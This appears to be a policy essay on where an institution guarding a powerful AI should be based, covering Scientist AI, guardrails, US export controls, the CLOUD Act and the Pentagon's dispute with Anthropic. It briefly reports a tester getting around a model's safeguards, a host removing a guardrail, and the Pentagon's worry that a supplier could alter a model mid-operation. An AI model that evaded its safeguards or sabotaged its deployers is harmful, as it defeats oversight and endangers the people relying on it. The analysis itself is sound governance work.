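# Choosing a Host Country for an Institution That Guards a Powerful AI

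## What an AI custodian guards and why its location matters

An AI custodian is an institution that holds a powerful AI system and decides who may use it and for what. One is needed when a system is too dangerous to release but too useful to destroy. Every custodian has a seat, the country where it is legally established and has its head office. It also needs servers, which may be in the same country or another. A host state is any state with the seat or servers on its territory. Its courts can issue orders to the custodian, its police can enter the building, and the custodian depends on its intelligence services to catch foreign spies there.

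Private companies already do part of an AI custodian's job. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, was too risky for general release, and gave it to a small group of firms. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone picked the recipients, and that all of the first ones were American technology companies. The Bank of England pressed for access on behalf of British banks, while the White House budget office told cabinet departments that it was preparing access for them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, objected that private individuals were deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. He wanted an agency in charge of such decisions, which would have to be based in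 some country.

### A scientific AI without goals

Bengio also works on the kind of system that a custodian might one day hold. The leading AI companies mostly build agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a non-agentic alternative that predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own. They break agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one state of the world over another). They argue that humans can lose control of an AI in the ways they fear only if it has all three. Their design keeps the intelligence, drops the goals, and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities.

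The design has two components. A world model generates theories that would explain the data $D$, and weighs each theory $T$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The factor $P(D \mid T)$ measures how well the theory predicts the data. The factor $P(T)$ favours short theories, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits cost a theory a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and averages over the theories:

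$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two equally short theories of how a virus enters a cell fit the data equally well. One gives a certain mutation a 90% chance of making the virus more infectious, and the other gives it a 10% chance. The machine should average the two and output 50%, whereas an ordinary neural network might use only one theory and produce an overconfident estimate. Nobody can list every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the weighted average across all of them.

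The system's honesty depends on how it interprets text. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat what people write. A Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a sentence and treat the sentence's truth as one possible reason they wrote it. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they believe something false. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next. The podcast host Wiblin, interviewing Bengio in April 2026, compared the system to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains. The system could still do a good deal of science by ranking experiments by how much each would narrow down the competing theories. Humans would then carry out the experiments.

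No one has finished building such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among any group of predictors with similar error, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper argues that both factors should be small but concedes that nobody can compute either directly. It also sets requirements for preparing the training data without supplying a complete method. Critics doubt that the approach will work in practice or arrive in time to matter.

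Bengio told Wiblin that the same "non-agentic" predictor can serve as the core of an agent, since a user can ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and then take the best one. Whether the system only answers questions therefore depends partly on the people who hold it.

### Why states would want its answers

The safety argument covers harm that originates in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse. The 2026 paper says this plainly, and Bengio told Wiblin that he offers no guarantee that the AI "won't be used for something bad by bad people." If anything, honesty makes misuse easier. A general who suspects an AI of hidden aims has a reason not to rely on it, and he wouldn't have that reason with a predictor that has no aims.

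A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can both ask which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies, and the true answer is the same for both. A trustworthy probability that a conventional weapon design will work could spare a state a series of failed tests, including some that its rivals would have noticed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed bioweapons, explosives and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses.

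Something close to this has already happened with ciphers, though with ordinary AI models. In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards do not share the flaws. Still, a state that learned of such a weakness before anyone else might be able to read its rivals' messages, and would have a strong reason to keep the weakness secret.

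The proposed defence against misuse is a guardrail, a check that estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase passes a threshold. In the 2026 design, the guardrail sits in code around the predictor, and human designers choose both the harm and the threshold. The choice of host country matters because whoever controls the installation can raise the threshold, redefine harm as harm to its own side, or run the predictor with no guardrail at all. Bengio seems well aware of this problem. In an interview for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he spoke of having to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination."

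### What the custodian holds

The most obvious asset is the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored as files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The custodian may not notice the theft, and no one can take the copy back. Anyone with the copy and enough computing power can run the model on their own terms.

The query logs record who asked what, and when. A few weeks of a defence ministry's questions could reveal which weapon it is working on and where its engineers are stuck. The refused questions may be more damaging if leaked, because together they list dangerous ideas and the names of the people who asked about them. But without logs, a custodian cannot tell whether somebody is gathering the information to build a weapon through a series of questions that each look harmless.

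Unpublished results are smaller than the weights and in one respect harder to guard. An attack on a cipher may fit on a few pages, and a competent reader can use it without the model or a data centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the two companies decided not to publish their methods after the cryptography findings. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that they were restricting access to the research.

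A custodian also guards its staff's knowledge of how to train the system, how to phrase a question so that the answer is useful, and where the guardrail fails. Perhaps only a few people have this knowledge. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had roughly 40 employees in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Such knowledge is harder to secure than a server because employees go home, travel, and change jobs.

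### Compulsion, sanctions and espionage

Compulsion is a state's use of legal power to make the custodian hand over, alter, share or switch off its system. Different forms of compulsion do different damage.

In a forced handover, the state takes a copy of something the custodian holds. Query logs are easy to demand because courts routinely order companies to produce records. In December 2026, a US judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records in litigation over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian newsroom The Logic reported. A similar order could require a custodian to hand over its logs, and a broader law could cover the AI's weights.

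Forced sharing leaves the custodian in charge but obliges it to serve the state, for instance by answering questions from the host's agencies that it would refuse from anyone else. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI described "close consultation" with the US government on what to disclose about the cryptographic flaws and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the role of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, to a secret regulatory regime. The agency disputed reports that it had asked the companies to pause such research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). A custodian could be in a similar position, with no written order to challenge or publish.

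A forced shutdown takes the system away from everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.

Sanctions are a state's ban on dealings with a named person, body or country, enforced through banks and suppliers. States other than the host can impose them. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, although the court sits in The Hague and the United States is not a member. A sanctioned custodian might keep its model weights and its building but be unable to pay salaries or buy replacement chips.

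Espionage is secret theft, by outsiders who break in or insiders who already have access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime atomic laboratory in Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The laboratory had fences, guards and mail censors, but Fuchs was authorized to be inside.

### Legal protection and neutrality

A custodian's legal form gives some protection against these dangers, but perhaps less than founders hope. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures." A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it is still subject to the courts of its host country, and ordinary domestic law rarely offers protection from them.

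Immunity protects an organisation from court proceedings and from enforcement against its property. A judge in the host state could not order an immune custodian to produce its logs, and a creditor could not seize its servers. Immunity binds the states that have agreed to it, so a judge elsewhere may not recognise it. An organisation can also waive its immunity, so a host state may press it to do so.

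Inviolability bans host-state officials from entering the premises or searching the archives without consent. Much of a custodian's protection depends on whether "archives" covers weights and logs, and whether it still covers them on a rented server in someone else's building. Inviolability restrains officials who respect the law, but it does not stop burglars or require the power company to supply electricity.

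A host agreement is a contract under international law between an organisation and its host state. It sets out the organisation's immunity, inviolability and other rights, often including tax exemptions and residence permits for foreign staff. An ordinary company cannot expect one, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one, and so does the International Committee of the Red Cross, although it is a private body.

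People often hope that an institution's seat will bring it neutrality, but the word has two meanings. State neutrality is a state's legal duty, and its wider policy, of staying out of other states' wars. Institutional neutrality is an organisation's own rule against taking sides in conflicts or political controversies. An organisation can therefore be partisan in a neutral country, or neutral in a country that belongs to a military alliance.

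### Four candidate seats

The candidates are a great power (the United States or China), Canada, Switzerland, and a treaty-based organisation. LawZero already works in Canada, and LawZero (2026) announced that Canada had joined Germany in promising it up to C$300 million. A treaty-based organisation is created by states through a treaty, governed by them as members, and has its own legal personality. It also needs a host country, because it is a legal form rather than a place.

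A strong host country can better protect the custodian from thieves, but it is also better able to seize the AI itself. A capable security service can check the backgrounds of the custodian's employees, watch its networks for intruders and warn it about foreign agents. The service would then learn who holds the keys, how the network fits together and which employees have debts. A government that later decided to seize the weights would start with that knowledge. A host with a small security service learns less and poses less of a threat, but it leaves the custodian more exposed to everyone else's spies and may be able to offer little help when a larger country threatens sanctions.

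Founders can avoid starting from a favourite country by working through the choice in steps. They first trace which states can exert power over the institution through its registration, premises, people, suppliers and money. Next they compare the four candidates and look at how the Red Cross committee, as a private body, has kept or lost its neutrality. Then they prepare for sanctions and for espionage, which is possible in any country, and consider whether to divide the institution between countries and how it could move if a host turned hostile. Finally, they weigh the candidates against each other and settle the terms to negotiate.

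## First step: tracing which states can reach the institution

Registering a custodian in Geneva gives the Swiss state power over it but doesn't reduce any other state's power. A state can act on a custodian through five links: its registration, its premises and servers, its people, its suppliers, and its money. Tracing all five early is useful because the resulting list of countries tends to include one that nobody chose, usually the United States.

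### The five links

Judges in the country where the custodian is registered, its seat, can demand its records, remove its directors or dissolve it. The seat also affects how other countries treat the custodian. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, requires a licence for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from May, the requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. A custodian with its seat in Beijing would therefore still be subject to the licence requirement if it put its servers in Montreal.

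Local police can search the custodian's premises and seize its servers, even if the custodian has its seat in another country. If the custodian rents the servers, states can also give orders to their owner, who may be from a third country.

People answer to both the country they live in and their country of citizenship. The host state decides whether foreign staff may stay. The United States goes further than most countries and regulates some of what its citizens do abroad, including work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain foreign military intelligence. A custodian's system might receive questions about viruses and explosives every day, and an American in Geneva who approved an answer for a foreign defence ministry could be breaking US law even if the custodian had no other American ties. A US federal court can also subpoena an American living overseas.

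Suppliers must obey their own governments, which can order them to stop supplying the institution. Electricity and internet service normally come from companies in the host country, while chips and the software that runs them mostly come from American companies.

A state can gain power over the custodian by funding it, since it can attach conditions to a grant, or by issuing the currency the custodian uses. Dollar payments usually pass through banks in the United States. US sanctions law covers foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Foreign banks often comply with US sanctions too. PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post office, closed the accounts of several customers with links to Cuba because of the sanctions, according to a news item that ran with Swissinfo's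 *US restricts Switzerland's access to AI chips*.

### How a US court order reaches data abroad

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. The Supreme Court was about to decide whether a US warrant could reach such data when Congress changed the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control," wherever it keeps the data. The US Justice Department maintains that the act only put an established principle into writing and still applies only to companies subject to US jurisdiction.

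An order has to pass four tests before it reaches a custodian's data:

1. **Jurisdiction.** The company must have enough contact with the United States, and the bar can be low. Global Data Review (2019) described a German cloud company that fell under US jurisdiction because it regularly sold to American customers through its website. A custodian that charges American laboratories for answers might find itself in the same position.
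2. **Type of service.** The Act covers providers of communication services and of remote computing. The statute defines remote computing as a service to the public, and a custodian that vets every user could argue that it offers no such thing. Ordinary US subpoenas don't have this limit, though they also depend on possession, custody or control.
3. **Control.** Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, explains that control replaces location as the deciding factor. The article places past court decisions on a graph with two axes, one for a company's legal control over the data and one for its day-to-day control. An American parent company has a good deal of legal control over its Swiss subsidiary's files even if it never opens them. A contractor that runs the servers has day-to-day control but perhaps no legal right to the contents.
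4. **Probable cause.** For a warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime.

Query logs are the most exposed, because they record what users sent and received. Weights are harder to reach this way while they sit on the custodian's own machines. But if the custodian rents servers from an American cloud company, the weights become customer data held by an American company. The custodian could encrypt them and keep the keys, so that the cloud company could surrender only an unreadable file. This works well for a backup, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run.

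American police may still be able to reach data stored with a purely Canadian company. The CLOUD Act allows agreements that let each country's police send orders directly to companies in the other. Canada and the United States have been negotiating one since 2022 without reaching a deal, according to the American legal publication Lawfare. The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) warned that Bill C-22, a proposed Canadian law on police access to data, could let US law enforcement obtain data stored in Canada even when Canadian companies hold it.

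### Export controls that follow the goods

A US court order applies to a person or company, while US export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge, even after these change hands. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the United States claims authority over everything inside the country, including goods in transit, and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also claims authority over foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content, usually more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% if they are going to a few heavily restricted countries.

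The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers goods that may contain no American parts at all. For advanced AI chips it applies in either of two cases:

- The chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan from an American design, with American design software, qualifies.
- The factory that made the chip, or a piece of equipment essential to making it, is itself the direct product of listed US technology. A chip designed in Zurich would qualify if the factory relied on such a machine.

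The version for AI chips covers every destination in the world. A custodian that bought from a European chip designer would therefore probably still be under US control, since advanced chip factories depend on American tools. A chip that is subject to the rules doesn't always need a licence. BIS decides separately which destinations, buyers and uses require one, and it can add to them without first extending its authority over the chip.

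### When showing something counts as exporting it

Under the same rules, an American engineer in Boston who shows controlled source code to a French colleague has exported it to France. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Outside the United States, it is called a deemed re-export. For example, a Swiss custodian that shows controlled US technology to an Indian employee in Geneva has re-exported it to India. Letting someone read a document or hear an explanation can count as sharing the technology. Sharing a password requires the same permission as sharing the technology if the sender knows the recipient will use it to gain access.

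There are exceptions for regular employees, but some impose conditions on the employer. One of them lets an employer share technology with staff from a wider range of countries if it screens them for contacts in arms-embargoed states and keeps the records for at least five years. The employer must also give those records to BIS on request, so a custodian that relied on this exception would be keeping files on its own staff that a foreign government could obtain.

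Universities mostly avoid the problem because the rules exempt basic research that the researchers intend to publish. Once a custodian decides to keep a result secret, the exemption no longer applies, and the result falls under US control if it has one of the American connections described above. Work done entirely in Canada with no controlled American technology would still fall outside US control.

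The law is less settled for the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving someone the weights probably releases technology, while letting them type questions and read answers probably does not. The Commerce Department took the broader view in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

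The regulations once also covered weights trained abroad. They treated the weights of the most powerful models as a product of the data centre that trained them, so a model trained in Montreal could fall under US export law solely because the data centre used American-controlled chips. BIS removed this control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but a later administration could bring it back. Founders should avoid building on an American company's confidential weights or training code, which would give the finished system an American connection from the start. They should also think carefully before sending a copy to the United States for testing, because US rules would apply to it on arrival.

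### Chips, the hardest dependency

A custodian would find its source of advanced chips harder to replace than its bank or landlord. Swissinfo reported that no other country came close to producing the latest generation of American AI chips. If the United States stopped sales, the chips already in the building would keep working for a time, but the custodian could not add more or replace those that failed. It might also lose some software, because BIS applies the same controls to licence keys as to the software or hardware they unlock. If BIS imposes an export licence requirement after the sale, later keys and renewals need a licence too.

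The US government has already ranked potential host countries by how freely they could buy AI chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule known as the AI diffusion rule. It exempted 18 countries from its main restrictions, including Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Switzerland was in the second tier, with a limit on the computing power it could import. Swissinfo reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for leaving Switzerland off the exempt list. According to *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, by CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology in politics, a company that met strict security requirements could have received a larger allowance of up to about 320,000 Nvidia H100-type chips by 2027.

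The Swiss government paid an American law firm half a million francs to lobby against the limit, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips*. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland's top economic official visited Washington twice within about two weeks that spring, the second time just after the United States had announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. A custodian in Switzerland would have been a minor issue in those talks.

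Under the diffusion rule, a custodian with its seat and servers in Canada could have bought chips without a national limit. One in Switzerland would have had to compete with Swiss universities and companies for a share of the quota. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that helping to train a very powerful model for an organisation headquartered outside the favoured countries was a red flag. If the custodian had its seat in Switzerland and its servers in Canada, the company running the Canadian data centre would have had to consider whether the custodian might send the weights somewhere that required a licence.

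The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how either country would fare today, but it shows that the United States can put a neutral and friendly state in the second tier without explanation.

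The rule that formally replaced it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that use chips in other countries over the internet. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to organisations headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

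The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. This is roughly 760 H100 chips by the conversion that CH++ used for the Swiss allowance. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centres that work as one system. It also notes that the rule covers chips already installed if their owner later starts serving such customers above the threshold.

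The November rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Canada and Switzerland are not on the list, so a custodian in either country can currently buy chips without meeting these requirements. The limit on serving Chinese organisations applies equally in both countries. BIS designed that limit for companies that rent out computing power, and it is unclear whether the limit would cover a custodian that only answers questions. If it did, a custodian that had promised to serve all countries on equal terms might need the US government's permission to keep that promise.

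The host government would also have reason to worry, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the licence list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. A Swiss or Canadian minister could therefore press the custodian to turn away Chinese users to protect the whole country's chip supply.

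### A worked inventory

A hypothetical custodian has its seat in Switzerland and its servers in Canada. It runs on American-designed chips, 12 of its 60 staff are US citizens, and it receives 40% of its income in dollars. It has no American office. In the table, we assume that it has no immunity.

| Link | Which state can do what | Can the custodian cut it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Switzerland can demand records, remove directors or dissolve the custodian | Only by moving the seat, which gives the same power to another state | New legal status, tax terms and residence permits |
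| Premises and servers | Canada can search the data centre, seize machines or order a shutdown | Yes, by moving the servers, which gives the power to a new host | A second data centre, or weeks offline |
| People | The United States can restrict its citizens' weapons-related work and subpoena them. Switzerland and Canada can refuse permits to foreign staff | Partly, by keeping Americans away from certain work | Fewer people for sensitive jobs. Dismissing all 12 would cost a fifth of the staff |
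| Suppliers | The United States can block new chips and software keys, and limit whom the chips serve | No, but spare chips buy time | Money tied up in chips that lose value |
| Money | The United States can block dollar payments and forbid American donors to give | Largely, by moving to francs or euros | Exchange costs, and the loss of donors who won't switch |

The United States hosts no part of the institution but has direct power over it through three of the five links. Moving the servers from Canada to Switzerland would put the whole institution under one host but leave those three links in place. The move would also be a re-export of controlled chips, so the custodian would have to check US rules first.

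The number of Americans on staff matters less than what they do. Twelve Americans in fundraising would give Washington little influence over the system, but it would be a serious weakness if two of the three people who hold the decryption keys were American, because a subpoena or a licence requirement could take both away from their work on the same day. The custodian can fix this by giving the keys to people of several nationalities, which is much easier than refusing to hire Americans and less likely to break discrimination law.

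The loss of dollar income is fairly easy to plan for. Suppose the custodian receives the equivalent of 50 million francs a year, 20 million of it in dollars, and spends 45 million. If the dollars stopped, it would be short by 15 million a year, and a reserve of 30 million in francs would last two years. The custodian can use the reserve only while its Swiss bank keeps the account open, a risk that the preparations against sanctions should cover.

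The custodian can budget for spare chips in the same way. If the system needs 800 chips and 5% fail each year, 160 spares would cover four years and add a fifth to the initial purchase. They would keep the current system running but would probably not be enough to train a successor. Even unused, the spares would be subject to US export rules, so the custodian might need a licence to send them to another country.

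## A great power as host: the United States and China

The custodian in the example above has no American office, yet Washington can act on it through its staff, its suppliers and its money. Moving to the United States might gain it American protection, but would also give Washington the two links it lacks, registration and premises. These matter most for a forced handover, because officials can then take a court order to the room where the weights are. China has less power than the United States over institutions abroad, because fewer of them depend on its chips and banks, but at least as much over those on its own soil.

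### What Washington can demand

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In 2023, the Biden administration used the act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

A custodian that already answers questions for hospitals and universities would have little ground for refusing a Pentagon priority order for answers. It might have a stronger case for refusing to hand over its weights. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The custodian could argue that it never supplies weights, and that its guardrail is one of its regular terms. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument works for AI.

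The government can also stop people from talking about their inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications, and the Patent Office must keep an application secret if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and can go to prison for disclosing the invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had designed. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

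A custodian can avoid secrecy orders by never applying for a patent. This is harder for its users, because a company that builds a new sensor or cipher from the system's answers will probably want to patent it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is harder to avoid. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no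 appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

A scientific AI could produce restricted nuclear data by answering a physicist's question well. The custodian's query logs would then contain secrets that most of its staff had no clearance to read. Clearances for such data generally go only to US citizens, so the custodian's foreign employees could lose access to its records. Congress has not passed a similar rule restricting information about biology or AI.

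The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter. BIS normally publishes changes to its export rules, but with this letter it can tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. By then Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months.

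### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their contracts allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

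According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the Pentagon held that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Any custodian that lets a defence ministry ask its AI questions could end up in the same argument, because the custodian's job is to refuse some lawful uses.

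A later ruling by the same court, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

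Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon formalised the designation on 3 March, and on 4 March the official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that a deal was "very close".

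The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so founders can't tell from this case whether a court would stop an order to hand over weights or remove a guardrail.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Anthropic could challenge one of them in an ordinary federal court in California, but the other, a supply-chain act from 2018, sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March, and the two courts reached opposite results:

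- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's ban, the contractor boycott and the designation under the first statute.
- On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act.
- On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The factual dispute was whether Anthropic could tamper with the military's AI. In a memo, the Pentagon warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. It also accused Anthropic of demanding a say in operational decisions and of growing hostile in the press. Anthropic showed that it could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivery. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than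 any other "black box" model, and its case rested on whether it could trust the company.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that it had denied the company a hearing and exceeded its authority under the statute. She noted that agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model during the case, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

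The judges in Washington worried more about what a supplier might build into a model before delivery. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the designation, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

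That ruling is bad for a custodian in the United States, because a guardrail that the custodian designed and the Pentagon can't remove is a limit built in before delivery. The custodian could avoid the label's direct effects by never selling to the government. But it might rent servers from a cloud company that does, and Hegseth's original order would have forced that company to choose between the custodian and the government. Lin found no legal authority for the boycott, and the D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon was still letting contractors use Claude in work for other clients.

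Lin's judgment also protects a custodian less than it first appears to. Her free-speech ruling depended on Anthropic's public criticism, so a custodian that refused discreetly, as many diplomats would advise, might have a weaker case. It would have to argue that the government broke the statute or denied it a hearing. Lin also suggested that Congress left the usual hearings out of the statute because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries with no constitutional right to a hearing. A custodian with servers in Virginia and its seat abroad might therefore get less protection from American courts than one with its seat in the United States.

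Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold until the D.C. Circuit case ends, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported after Lin's August ruling that the government would probably appeal against that too. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling bars it from enforcing the wider boycott.

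### The export letter of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

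The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the flaw could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had used a narrow trick to find a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hegseth welcomed the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which did little to ease suspicions of a vendetta against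 the company.

The legal dispute was over whether access to a model is an export at all. When someone in Paris sends Claude a question, the weights stay on the server in America and only text comes back. The Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt that this is an export:

- Using a model over the internet resembles cloud computing, which BIS did not treat as an export.
- In 2016, BIS explained that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.
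- The rule on deemed exports exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.
- The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the letter to all foreigners.

Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

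The government has two plausible replies. First, access can leak some of what the weights contain, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). Second, the answers may themselves be controlled technology. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, and a good answer about a missile part or a cyber weapon might well qualify. The essay objects that the Commerce Department restricted the models and never named any particular answers. Still, the second reply could be stronger against a scientific custodian than against Anthropic, since the custodian would mostly produce detailed technical answers.

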